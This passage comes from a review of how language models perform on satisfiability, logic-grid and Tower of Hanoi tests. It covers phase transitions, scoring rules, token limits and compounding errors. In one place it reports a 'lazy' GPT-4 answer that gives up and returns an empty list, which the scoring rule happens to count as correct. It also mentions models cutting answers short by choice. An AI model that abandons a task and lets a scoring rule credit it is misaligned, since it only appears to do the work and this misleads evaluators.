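| 20 | 86 | 4.3 | 10.8 | 1 in 97,000 |
| 20 | 160 | 8 | 0.0006 | 1 in 1.9 billion |

Suppose a tester keeps ten variables and raises the density. The prompt gets longer, solutions become scarcer, and the share of satisfiable formulas falls from nearly all to nearly none. If accuracy falls over the first half of that range, the cause could be any of these changes or the extra search. If she instead keeps the density at 4.3 clauses per variable and doubles the number of variables, the prompt doubles in length and a random guess becomes about 300 times less likely to satisfy the formula. At about that density, roughly 86% of three-variable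 formulas are satisfiable, compared with fewer than half of 200-variable formulas, so a point on a curve that pools different sizes mixes very different sets of problems.

Testers can separate some of these quantities. Zhao and colleagues did so in SATQuest with the pairs described in the previous section, which keep the numbers of variables and clauses fixed while the answer changes. Hazra and colleagues used a program to count the solutions to each of their roughly 5,000 formulas, so they could plot accuracy against the satisfiability ratio for satisfiable formulas only, with separate curves for the hard and easy regions.

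A tester can also choose a solution in advance and reject any clause that it violates, which guarantees a satisfiable formula at any density. But this creates a new cue, because it rules out one of the eight possible sign patterns for each clause. Across the remaining seven, a variable's sign agrees with the hidden solution four times in seven rather than half the time. On a long formula, setting each variable to match its more common sign would recover much of the solution.

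In ZebraLogic, two of the measures are impossible to separate. Lin and colleagues start from a finished grid and a full set of clues, then remove a clue only if the solution stays unique. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, so its satisfiability ratio is always 1/(N!)^M.

### Length of the answer and depth of forced steps

Some problems are long to answer without being hard to search. The usual example is the Tower of Hanoi. It isn't a constraint problem in the strict sense, since it asks for a sequence of moves, but it often appears in the same debates. A stack of n disks, largest at the bottom, stands on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other n − 1 must all be on the spare peg, and afterwards they must all move again on top of it. The minimum number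 of moves is therefore

$$T(n) = 2\,T(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1, \qquad T(1) = 1.$$

The Tower of Hanoi takes 7 moves with three disks, 1,023 with ten and 1,048,575 with twenty. A simple rule gives every move, so the player never has to guess or backtrack. A Boolean formula with ten variables has 1,024 candidate assignments to search, but its solution is only ten values long.

Another setting is the number of steps that follow automatically from a guess. In the dinner example, ordering the burger and leaving out the pie forced the soup in, which forced the ravioli out, a chain of two steps. Solvers follow such chains with a routine called unit propagation, which looks for clauses with only one way left to be satisfied.

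2-SAT lets a tester set the exact length of a chain of implications. The clause ¬x ∨ y means that if x is true, y must be true as well. In a chain of a hundred such clauses, making the first variable true forces the last to be true, with no choices along the way. A 2-SAT formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, setting it to true forces it to be false and setting it to false forces it to be true. A tester can therefore place a contradiction at the end of two chains of any length.

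The usual measure of backtracking is the conflict count, the number of contradictions a solver meets and backs out of. Lin and colleagues ran the solver Z3 on each puzzle 32 times and averaged the counts. A puzzle with zero conflicts can usually be solved by following one forced step after another, however many steps there are. The 2-SAT chain above, for example, would be deep but have no conflicts. A high count means the solver had to make guesses and undo many of them.

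### Length of the shortest proof

A resolution refutation is a proof that a formula is unsatisfiable. Each step merges a clause containing x with one containing ¬x, and the proof ends in an empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. The length of the shortest refutation measures how hard the formula is for resolution, independently of any particular solver.

Finding the shortest refutation of an arbitrary formula is rarely practical, so researchers use families of formulas for which mathematicians have worked out how the length of the shortest refutation grows. Verma uses two such families. One consists of the pigeonhole formulas from the first section, which have a variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. With four pigeons and three holes, there are 12 variables, four clauses that require each pigeon to have a hole, and 18 clauses that forbid any two pigeons to share one. The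 shortest resolution refutations of pigeonhole formulas grow exponentially. The solver Glucose ran into 7 conflicts on the 12-variable formula and 7,100 on one with 56 variables.

Tseitin formulas, the other family, encode conditions about odd and even numbers on a graph. For example, the vertices could be guests at a party, with an edge between each pair who may have shaken hands. Each edge is a variable, and each guest reports whether they shook an odd or even number of hands. Every handshake adds two to the total over all guests, so the total must be even. If an odd number of guests report odd numbers, at least one report is wrong, and the formula is unsatisfiable.

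The length of a resolution proof of this depends on which guests could have shaken hands with each other. Suppose the possible handshakes form a ladder, with two long rows of guests joined by rungs. A proof can start at one end and work along, with only two possible handshakes connecting the finished part to the rest, so its length grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of guests. In a graph called an expander, every sizeable group has many links to the guests outside it, so the shortest proofs grow exponentially.

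Verma compared ladders with expanders in which every guest had three possible handshakes. Both kinds of formula have about 2.67 clauses per variable and no clause with more than three variables. At about 60 variables, Glucose had a median of 117 conflicts on the ladders and 5,550 on the expanders. Random unsatisfiable formulas were much denser, with six clauses per variable, but had a median of only 43.5 conflicts. Solver effort can therefore vary separately from density. The ladders and expanders are not perfectly matched, though, because the ladder's corners produce eight shorter clauses that a reader could notice.

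A conflict count is only a proxy for proof length, because it depends on the solver's rules for choosing variables and a solver may find a proof much longer than the shortest one. Verma checked the comparison with five other solvers. The counts varied a lot, but from 36 variables upwards every solver encountered at least seven times as many conflicts on the expanders.

### Worst cases and single instances

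NP-completeness describes whole families of problems, so it cannot replace these measures. Crawford and Auton point out that exponential growth in solving time could make problems with three variables unsolvable, or could have no practical effect until the problems were too large to write down.

A single formula has no growth rate at all. A program that contained nothing but that formula's answer would "solve" it immediately.

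A problem's class is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of a test question. Logic grid puzzles are NP-complete as a family, but Lin and colleagues' collection includes some that need only straightforward deduction. 2-SAT is an easy class, but solving a formula with a thousand clauses by hand would take far longer than solving a small logic grid puzzle.

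## What happened when models were tested across the phase transition?

Two groups have tested language models on random 3-SAT formulas at densities on both sides of the phase transition, and their accuracy curves are quite different. Hazra and colleagues found that accuracy fell at intermediate densities and recovered at higher ones. Zhang and colleagues found that most models did well at densities where the formulas were satisfiable, but got nearly everything wrong at higher densities. The groups used different formula sizes and scoring rules, which probably account for most of the difference.

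### Formulas with up to ten variables

Hazra and colleagues generated 60,000 formulas with 3 to 10 variables and 1 to 11 clauses per variable, so the longest had 110 clauses. About two-thirds were satisfiable. They tested the models on a random sample of roughly 6,000 formulas in the 2024 version of the study and 5,000 in the 2025 version.

Each formula could appear as the menu puzzle from the first section or as bare lists of numbers. Hazra and colleagues used both the yes-or-no version and the search version, which requires a witness if the formula is satisfiable. In the search version, a model earned credit on an unsatisfiable formula by returning an empty answer and did not have to prove that no solution exists.

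The 2024 version focused on GPT-4 Turbo and compared it with five other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 Turbo did well at low and high densities, but its search accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region around the transition. The other five models' accuracy did not recover at high densities, a pattern that Hazra and colleagues call easy-hard-hard.

For the April 2025 revision, Hazra and colleagues tested newer models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The first four all showed an easy-hard-easy curve, again with about 10% accuracy in the hard region. Adding three solved examples to the prompt made no difference there. R1 was also less accurate in the hard region than elsewhere, but it was still more accurate there than the other four were on easy formulas. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a second reasoning model reported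 only in the appendix, also outperformed the non-reasoning models.

When GPT-4 Turbo only had to translate the menu puzzle into a formula for a solver to solve, accuracy was close to 100% at every density, so misunderstanding the puzzle doesn't explain the low scores.

Among satisfiable formulas, the ordinary models did better when the satisfiability ratio, the share of assignments that are solutions, was higher. This held in both the easy and hard regions. R1's accuracy stayed about the same as the ratio fell.

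Two further tests used 2-SAT and a form of Horn-SAT, both of which have fast algorithms. In Horn-SAT, no clause has more than one unnegated variable. A solver can settle a Horn formula without guessing by starting with every variable false and making true only those that a clause forces. R1 was nearly perfect on both problems. The ordinary models' accuracy dipped near the 2-SAT transition and showed no clear pattern on Horn-SAT.

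The dip on 2-SAT is difficult to attribute to computational hardness, because 2-SAT is easy at every density. A shortage of solutions could explain it better. About 84% of the formulas in each set were unsatisfiable, so the scores on both problems should be compared with the roughly 84% overall that a program would get by always answering "no solution".

### From "incapable" to "step-change"

In 2024 Hazra and colleagues concluded that language models are "incapable of performing true reasoning". They also thought larger models were unlikely to do radically better in the hard region, because no known rule of thumb works well near the transition, so even solvers have to use brute-force search.

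DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In the April revision, Hazra and colleagues wrote that R1 "shows signs of having learned the underlying reasoning" and could be a "step-change". Their abstract for a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, still contained the older conclusion. The final version, published at the COLM conference later that year, keeps the new conclusion and adds confidence intervals.

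R1 doesn't strictly refute the prediction about larger models. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, which was one of the models that scored about 10%. The main difference between them is R1's reinforcement learning, although R1 could also write more. It was allowed up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before its answer, while V3 was allowed 8,000 for its reasoning and answer combined. V3's limit probably didn't hold it back, because the ordinary models wrote about the same amount however long the formula was.

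### What result would have counted as reasoning?

Hazra and colleagues attribute success on easy formulas to statistical cues and failure on hard ones to a lack of reasoning. On this reading, only high accuracy in the hard region can count as evidence that a model reasons. The claim was still testable, and they changed their minds because of R1's results.

The inference from failure is the weaker part of the argument, because a model could follow a solver's procedure and still often fail on hard formulas through occasional slips. Suppose it checks each clause correctly 99% of the time and any slip ruins the answer. It would succeed 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) on an easy formula that takes one pass through 20 clauses, but only 12% of the time (0.99²¹⁵) on a hard one that takes five passes through 43 clauses.

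A model could skip search and order each dish that more people like than dislike, leaving out the rest. By a rough estimate, this rule satisfies everyone in about 40% of ten-variable puzzles with 20 clauses and about 6% of those with 43. Hazra and colleagues saw ordinary models make tallies of this kind.

So accuracy can fall steeply towards the transition whether a model searches carelessly or doesn't search at all. Hazra and colleagues interpret this kind of fall as a sign that the ordinary models can't reason, but in R1 as a sign that its search is incomplete. The shape of the curve doesn't justify treating R1 differently, though its higher accuracy may.

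R1's steady accuracy on formulas with few solutions is better evidence. The tallying rule and random guessing should both fail more often as solutions become scarce, but a systematic search can still find the only solution if it runs to completion.

The recovery at high densities is harder to interpret. Nearly every formula there is unsatisfiable, so accuracy is roughly the share of formulas that the model calls unsolvable. The menu prompts also grew from about 500 tokens at low densities to about 1,200 at high ones, so a model could get most of these formulas right just by answering "no solution" to long prompts.

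A model could even earn credit by giving up. Hazra and colleagues print an example of what they call a "lazy" answer, to a formula with ten variables and 49 clauses. The model, which their 2024 version identifies as GPT-4, writes that solving the formula by hand is impractical and returns an empty answer. Under the scoring rule this means "unsatisfiable", which happens to be correct. The proof takes only two guesses:

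- **Variable 4 is true.** Two clauses then force variable 7 to be true. That forces 10 and 2 to be true as well, but another clause forbids 4, 10 and 2 from all being true.
- **Variable 4 is false.** If 3 is true, then 8 and 9 must both be true, which a clause forbids. If 3 is false, then 10 must be false, and one clause requires variable 1 to be true while another requires it to be false.

Most wrong answers in the hard region must have been of the opposite kind. At the density where half the formulas are unsatisfiable, a program that always returned an empty answer would score 50%, so a model that scores about 10% must be proposing solutions to most of the formulas that have none.

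### What ten variables can show

Hazra and colleagues attribute failure in the hard region partly to the "combinatorial explosion of possible assignments", but ten variables allow only 1,024 assignments, and the 49-clause formula above needed only two guesses. The ordinary models failed at a search that a patient person could do on paper, which is arguably a more serious weakness than failing at a very large search.

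For the same reason, R1's success shows that it could handle short searches but is little evidence about whether it could keep track of a long one. R1 probably wasn't just trying every assignment, because its allowance of 32,000 tokens comes to about 31 per assignment, too few to write out a check of 43 clauses each time. It must have ruled out many assignments at once, made good guesses, or answered without finishing. Hazra and colleagues report that its reasoning traces contain both backtracking and premature stops, which a later section examines.

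They acknowledge the limit on size themselves, pointing out that conventional solvers handle thousands of variables with perfect accuracy.

### Formulas with 75 variables

In the first experiment of their July 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues kept the number of variables at 75 and changed only the density, generating 320 formulas at each of five values: 3.5, 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5 clauses per variable. Even the shortest formulas had more than 260 clauses. The twelve models included GPT-5, OpenAI's older reasoning model o1, DeepSeek's reasoning model and four versions of Claude. The prompt asked for a verdict, a witness if there was one, and the number of guesses and contradictions along the way. Only the verdict counted toward the accuracy curves.

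At 3.5 clauses per variable, every formula was satisfiable and most models scored close to 100%. At 5.0 and above, most scored close to zero. Most models called nearly every formula satisfiable, so their accuracy followed the true share of satisfiable formulas. The high scores at low ratios are therefore not evidence of ability.

The four models without this strong bias were GPT-5, o1, DeepSeek's reasoning model and, surprisingly, GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 is much older and weaker than the other three, so varied answers alone are not a sign of reasoning. The model o1 leaned the other way, calling formulas unsatisfiable more often than the others did, and it lost accuracy at a ratio of 3.5, where that answer was always wrong.

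GPT-5 was the only model whose share of "satisfiable" verdicts fell steadily as density rose. The true share drops abruptly near a density of 4.26, whereas GPT-5's fell later and more gradually. GPT-5 may have been finding contradictions, since unsatisfiable formulas become easier to refute as clauses accumulate, and an imperfect searcher would refute more of them at 5.5 than at 4.5. Or it may have answered "unsatisfiable" more often simply because the prompts were longer, which would produce a similar slope. This experiment cannot separate the two explanations because length and density rise together when the number of variables is fixed. Zhang and colleagues therefore went on to test matched pairs of formulas.

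Timeouts may also have affected GPT-5's results. In a later run with only 50 variables, about 80% of its attempts did not finish.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models do not show the phase-transition behaviour of solvers, partly because the number of guesses the models reported did not peak near the transition. These counts are weak evidence, since a model can report a number without counting anything. Zhang and colleagues later set the counts aside because they did not match the solver's search depth.

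A solver's effort peaks near the transition, but its accuracy is 100% at every density if it has time to finish. A model that reasoned perfectly would therefore have a flat accuracy curve. Hazra and colleagues counted a dip in accuracy against the models, while Zhang and colleagues counted the lack of a peak in reported effort against them. These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities.

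*SATURN* (2025), a paper on training models with satisfiability problems, goes further and argues that the transitions seen in solvers are hardly observable when a person or a language model works through a formula step by step. It proposes a different estimate of difficulty, which accounted for about 70% of the variation in success for each of two models. This fit doesn't rule out an effect of density, and the dips that Hazra and colleagues found are evidence that density, or something that changes with it, matters.

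### Why the two curves differ

| | Hazra and colleagues, 2025 | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 3 to 10, pooled | 75 |
| Clauses per variable | 1 to 11 | 3.5 to 5.5, in five steps |
| Credit on a satisfiable formula | a valid witness (search version) | the answer "satisfiable" |
| Credit on an unsatisfiable formula | an empty answer | the answer "unsatisfiable" |
| Typical accuracy as density rises | high, then about 10%, then higher | near 100%, then near zero |

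The scoring explains much of the difference at low densities. A model could call every formula satisfiable and offer a witness based on a quick tally of likes and dislikes. Under the search rule, its accuracy would start to fall well before the transition, because its witnesses would fail more often as solutions became scarce. If only the verdict counted, it would score 100% until unsatisfiable formulas appeared. At high densities it would score almost zero under both rules. Its search curve would be easy-hard-hard, the pattern the weaker models showed in 2024.

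At high densities, a model's accuracy depends on how readily it answers "unsatisfiable", which depends partly on the number of variables in the formula. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used only unsatisfiable formulas with 3.5 to 4.0 clauses per variable and varied the number of variables from 5 to 140. The models recognized fewer of these formulas as unsatisfiable as the number of variables increased, with sharp drops from 25 variables upwards. The ten-variable formulas of Hazra and colleagues are below that point, and the 75-variable formulas are far above it. The two studies did not test identical sets of models, but this result suggests that many of the models Hazra and colleagues tested would have recovered less at high densities on larger formulas.

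The wording of the prompt may also matter. The 2024 menu prompt told models to return empty lists if no order worked. In the 2025 version, Hazra and colleagues put "Importantly" in front of that instruction and added a reminder to check carefully. The ordinary models of 2025 all recovered at high densities, whereas most of the 2024 models had not. The newer models could fully explain the difference, but a stronger reminder that "no solution" is an acceptable answer would also raise accuracy at those densities. Nobody seems to have tested both prompts on the same models.

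*The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) also found a bias towards "satisfiable". At the hardest levels tested, Llama3-70B called 80% of unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. These errors occurred under all three prompts and were more frequent under two of them than under the baseline.

### Newer models

The newest model with a published curve across the transition is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Existing satisfiability tests of later or stronger models do not vary density from one side of the transition to the other.

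*BeyondBench* (2025) comes fairly close to testing models across the phase transition. It generates 3-SAT formulas with 4 to 12 variables at densities from 2.5 to 4.5. But most formulas that small are still satisfiable at 4.5, so the test doesn't include densities where nearly all of them are unsatisfiable.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts satisfiability problems into levels of difficulty. Most models began to fail at Level 3, while GPT-5 Pro solved everything up to Level 6. Such a large difference between models of roughly the same period is a reason not to treat the 10% that ordinary models scored in early 2025 as a limit on language models in general.

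*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) tests the most recent models. It compares their performance on NP-complete problems and on related problems that have fast algorithms, using problem statements that AI agents had rewritten to make them harder. Of the twelve models, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best overall results, with 68.4% on the NP-complete problems and 94.4% on the others, but an open-source model came first on satisfiability. Because the rewriting changed the wording as well as the problems, these scores cannot show how GPT-5.6 Sol would perform on plain random formulas near the transition.

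## What does it mean when accuracy collapses on larger puzzles?

Many tests make a puzzle bigger and record how often models still solve it, without crossing a phase transition. Two studies from 2025, one on logic grids and one on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, found that accuracy fell almost to zero. Both presented this as a sign of basic limits on how models reason. Critics replied that some of the puzzles had no solution, that some answers were too long to write out, and that small mistakes add up over hundreds of moves.

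### Logic grids in 25 sizes

The ZebraLogic test from Lin and colleagues has 1,000 logic grid puzzles, 40 at each of 25 sizes. The sizes cover every combination of two to six houses and two to six attributes.

The generator removes clues while keeping the solution unique. It tries to remove direct clues ("the tea drinker lives in house 3") more often than vague ones ("the musician does not drink tea"), so the harder clues tend to remain. The finished puzzles have 10.4 clues on average, and none is redundant. If a model overlooks even one clue, more than one grid fits the rest, and the model can pick the right one only by luck.

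Each prompt included one solved example, and a puzzle counted as solved only if every cell was correct. Lin and colleagues ran each model once, except o1, which they ran three times, keeping the best result. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved, grouped by the number of possible grids. Only o1 and R1 are reasoning models.

| Model | All puzzles | Under 10³ grids | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
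|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.7 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2 | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.6 | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8 | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Most models struggled once a puzzle had more than about 10⁷ possible grids, roughly the size of four houses with five attributes, or once the solver Z3 ran into more than 20 conflicts. Lin and colleagues call this the "curse of complexity". This threshold applies mostly to ordinary models, since o1 and R1 still solved about three-quarters of the puzzles with 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ possible grids.

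Misread clues explain little of the drop in accuracy. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) had models translate the clues into a formal notation and left the deduction to a solver. On the largest ZebraLogic puzzles, a 30-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 scored 6.5% alone and 85.5% with the solver. The model could evidently read most of the clues, so its main difficulty was combining them.

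### Bigger models, more attempts, longer reasoning

Lin and colleagues then looked at three ways of using more computing power on the problem. One, using larger models, helped mainly on small puzzles. Going from Llama's 8-billion-parameter model to its 405-billion-parameter model raised accuracy on the smallest puzzles from 39.4% to 81.3%. The same change raised accuracy from zero to 1.5% on puzzles with 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ possible grids.

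Repeated attempts helped more than that. Lin and colleagues let GPT-4o try each puzzle 128 times, and it got at least one answer right on 69.1% of the puzzles. On puzzles with 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ possible grids, the figure was 49.0%, compared with 2.5% for a single attempt. Guessing can't explain this, because 128 random guesses at a puzzle with a million possible grids would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including the solution. So GPT-4o was capable of solving many of these puzzles, even though it rarely succeeded on a single attempt.

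Scoring 69.1% requires picking the right answer out of GPT-4o's 128 attempts whenever there is one. A majority vote raised the model's overall score from 31.7% to 38.0% at best, while a second model trained to rate answers raised it to 33.9% and asking GPT-4o to recheck its own work raised it to 33.0%. Lin and colleagues treat 69.1% as a theoretical ceiling because reaching it requires the answer key. That seems too pessimistic for this kind of puzzle, since a short program can test each grid against the clues once someone has put them into formal notation, and only the solution will pass. Even so, on puzzles with more than 10¹⁰ possible grids, 128 attempts produced a right answer only 7.0% of the time.

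Longer reasoning made the biggest difference. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote about 5,300 hidden tokens per puzzle, compared with about 540 for GPT-4o, and solved 71.4% of the puzzles, including 17.0% of the largest. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because OpenAI also trained o1-preview to reason this way, and GPT-4o might not have made good use of ten times as many tokens.

### Apple's four puzzles

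In June 2025, a team at Apple reported a sharper fall in accuracy in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2025). The team tested models on four puzzles whose size could be increased one step at a time.

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The player moves a stack of n disks between pegs, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** A row has n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and a gap between them. The two colours must swap sides by sliding into the gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour, and no checker may go backwards. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
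- **River Crossing.** A boat must carry n actors and their n agents across a river. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks and may move only the top block of a stack.

Shojaee and colleagues describe River Crossing and Checker Jumping as constraint satisfaction puzzles because each move must satisfy conditions on the current position. But these puzzles, like the other two, require a sequence of moves rather than a single set of values, so the answer gets longer as the puzzle grows.

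The study mainly compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move. The solution didn't have to be the shortest, but an attempt failed if it contained a single illegal move.

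Shojaee and colleagues found three regimes. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were more accurate. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, and the reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles approached the size where this happened. "Zero" is a little imprecise with 25 attempts, since a model that succeeds one time in twenty would fail all 25 about 28% of the time.

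Models failed at very different sizes on different puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which need 127 or 255 moves. On River Crossing, they mostly failed from three pairs upwards, though three pairs need only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the training data included few larger River Crossing puzzles because the web has few worked examples of them. They conclude that computational complexity alone cannot predict which puzzles will be hard for a model.

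Surprisingly, putting an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt barely changed accuracy, and the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it.

Marcus drew strong conclusions from these results in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*. He argued that systems that can't handle eight disks will not transform science, and that computers with gigabytes of memory don't have the excuse that people have for losing track.

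### The reply that began as a joke

The best-known reply, Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days. According to a footnote, Lawsen had the idea, ran the experiments and spotted a mistake in River Crossing, while Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, did most of the writing. Lawsen thought Claude deserved to be first author, but the preprint server's rules forbid that.

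Lawsen meant the rebuttal as a joke. *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes a later post in which he says he had intended "obvious satire" and was alarmed that readers couldn't tell it from real submissions. The Decoder reports that he called it a joke filled with errors. Many people missed the joke. Shin (2025) presented the rebuttal to a machine-learning journal club as the work of Anthropic researchers, then published a correction. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) still named Lawsen as the leader of the models' defenders in September 2025.

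Some of the joke critique's errors are easy to find. An early version assumed that models had to write out the full list of moves again at every step, and it stated five tokens per move but used ten in its formula. The critique also contained a correct objection. Shojaee and colleagues answer the main criticisms in an appendix to their revised paper.

### Puzzles with no solution

In River Crossing, a boat that holds three people cannot bring six or more pairs across. Lawsen correctly pointed out that the first version of the Apple paper included such puzzles and counted every attempt at them as a failure, so no model could have scored above zero on them.

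He also wrote that models had received zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but he gives no outputs that show this. Such an answer would be weak evidence of recognition anyway, because models sometimes call solvable puzzles impossible. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini several River Crossing puzzles without tools, and it sometimes declared solvable ones "logically impossible".

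Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs. In their reply, they explain that these need a boat for four, which changes the structure of the problem, but they don't plainly say that the original versions had no solution. They also point out that accuracy had mostly collapsed by three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved with a boat for two. This answers the objection for the models they tested, because the collapse began well before the puzzles became impossible.

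A collapse seen in one model may not occur in others. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles, with ten attempts at each. The model had little trouble when the boat held two, and it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four.

The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds because the puzzle can be solved without search. The boat holds four, so two pairs can cross, one pair can bring it back, and this can repeat until everyone is across after 197 crossings. Nobody is ever separated from their own agent, so every position is safe. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat that holds three. Five is the most pairs that boat can get across, and few solutions exist. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare this to a phase transition. Size was a poor measure of difficulty here, so a plot of accuracy against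 the number of pairs would be hard to interpret even without the impossible puzzles.

Lawsen also objected that the Blocks World prompt required the shortest sequence of moves, which is NP-hard to find, although the simulator accepted any legal sequence. A model that followed the instruction might have tried to solve a harder problem than the one Apple graded. The prompt printed in the revised paper no longer requires the shortest sequence.

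Such flaws are hard to avoid completely. Skaisgiris and colleagues examined the 21 ZebraLogic puzzles that their best system missed and traced two failures to ambiguous clues. In one puzzle, "cat" was a possible value for both "pet" and "animal", and a clue mentioned only the person "who has a cat".

### Answers too long to write out

Khan and colleagues estimate that a Tower of Hanoi move takes about eight tokens to write, and Lawsen estimates ten. Eight disks need 255 moves, or at most about 2,550 tokens, which is 4% of the 64,000 available. Thirteen disks need 8,191 moves, or between 65,500 and 81,900 tokens, so a complete answer doesn't fit even if the model writes nothing else.

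Twelve disks is a borderline case. One list of 4,095 moves takes 33,000 to 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit. But Apple instructed models to include the complete list whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning, and again in the final answer. Even at the lower estimate, two copies would slightly exceed the limit.

The models Apple tested were already failing at seven to nine disks. Khan and colleagues write that the limit makes failure inevitable at around 13 disks, and they mistakenly say this matches the failures Apple reported. Lawsen noticed the gap and suggested that models stop early by choice. He cites a replication on Twitter in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

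Shojaee and colleagues reply that their models typically made their first mistake long before the end of the solution. With eight disks it came at around move 40, and with ten disks, which need 1,023 moves, it came within about the first 100. A model that only ran out of space to write would make correct moves until its output was cut off. Shojaee and colleagues also removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper.

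Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle at four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth without breaking a rule. Answer length therefore doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks, though it would have guaranteed one at 13.

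### What an output cap can do

In other tests the token limit probably does matter. Skaisgiris and colleagues ran two 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on the original ZebraLogic puzzles, without a solver and with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The "instruct" version, trained to follow instructions without reasoning at length, solved 66.1%. The "thinking" version, trained to reason at length first, solved 27.5%. On puzzles with 10³ to 10⁶ possible grids, the instruct version solved 85.7% and the thinking version solved 7.9%.

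Taken at face value, this would mean that longer reasoning harms a model, the opposite of what Lin and colleagues found. Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning may lead the model to dwell on irrelevant details and become confused, and they do not attribute the result to the cap.

The token limit seems the likelier cause. On the same puzzles, o1-preview's hidden reasoning averaged about 5,300 tokens, which is more than the limit here. ZebraExtreme, a harder set that Skaisgiris and colleagues built, provides further evidence. Its 400 puzzles have seven or eight houses and five to ten attributes, and the largest have about 10⁴⁶ possible grids. The researchers raised the limit to 30,720 tokens for this set.

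When models only had to translate the clues for a solver, two of those that reason at length did far better on the new puzzles than on the largest of the old ones:

| Model, with a solver | Largest ZebraLogic puzzles (10¹⁰ to 10¹⁸ grids), 4,096 tokens | Smaller ZebraExtreme puzzles (10¹⁸ to 10³⁰ grids), 30,720 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 0% | 66.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8% | 86.3% |

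The puzzles in the right-hand column are bigger and have more text to translate, so they should be harder. The most natural explanation for the results is that the models finally had enough tokens to finish. However, the paper's main text and appendix give different token limits for the solver-assisted runs, though both give 4,096 for the models working alone.

Models that had to solve ZebraExtreme on their own still did poorly with a larger output limit. The best scored 1.25%, and gpt-oss-20b scored zero because every attempt hit the limit before it gave an answer. We can't tell from that zero whether the model was close to finishing or making no progress.

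### Small errors over many moves

Rare slips add up over a long list of moves, just as they do when a model checks many clauses. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, all m moves are right with probability

$$p^m.$$

With eight disks, an error rate of 0.27% per move cuts the success rate to about one half, because the solution takes 255 moves and 0.9973²⁵⁵ ≈ 0.5. Khan and colleagues calculate that with 13 disks, a model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time would finish only 44% of its attempts.

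Each extra disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the success rate. A model that starts at 90% would fall to 81%, 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% as disks are added one at a time. On a plot against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model's error rate per move stays the same.

Shojaee and colleagues answer a narrower version of this objection. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and critics had suggested that these random choices were bound to produce a mistake in a long answer. To test this, Shojaee and colleagues ran R1 at "temperature zero", a setting that always takes the most probable token. R1 still collapsed, at eight disks, whereas with random choices it had solved 18.2% at eight disks and collapsed at nine. Randomness is therefore not the main cause. But a model's most probable next move can also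 be wrong, and these errors compound in the same way.

Judging roughly from the reported numbers, a constant error rate might be enough to explain R1's collapse. If R1 solves 18.2% of puzzles at eight disks, the squaring rule predicts about 3% at nine, and a model with that success rate would have a 43% chance of failing all 25 attempts.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, was nearly perfect at five disks with thinking switched on. The last column of the table assumes this means 24 successes in 25 attempts, or 96%, and shows what a constant error rate would then predict.

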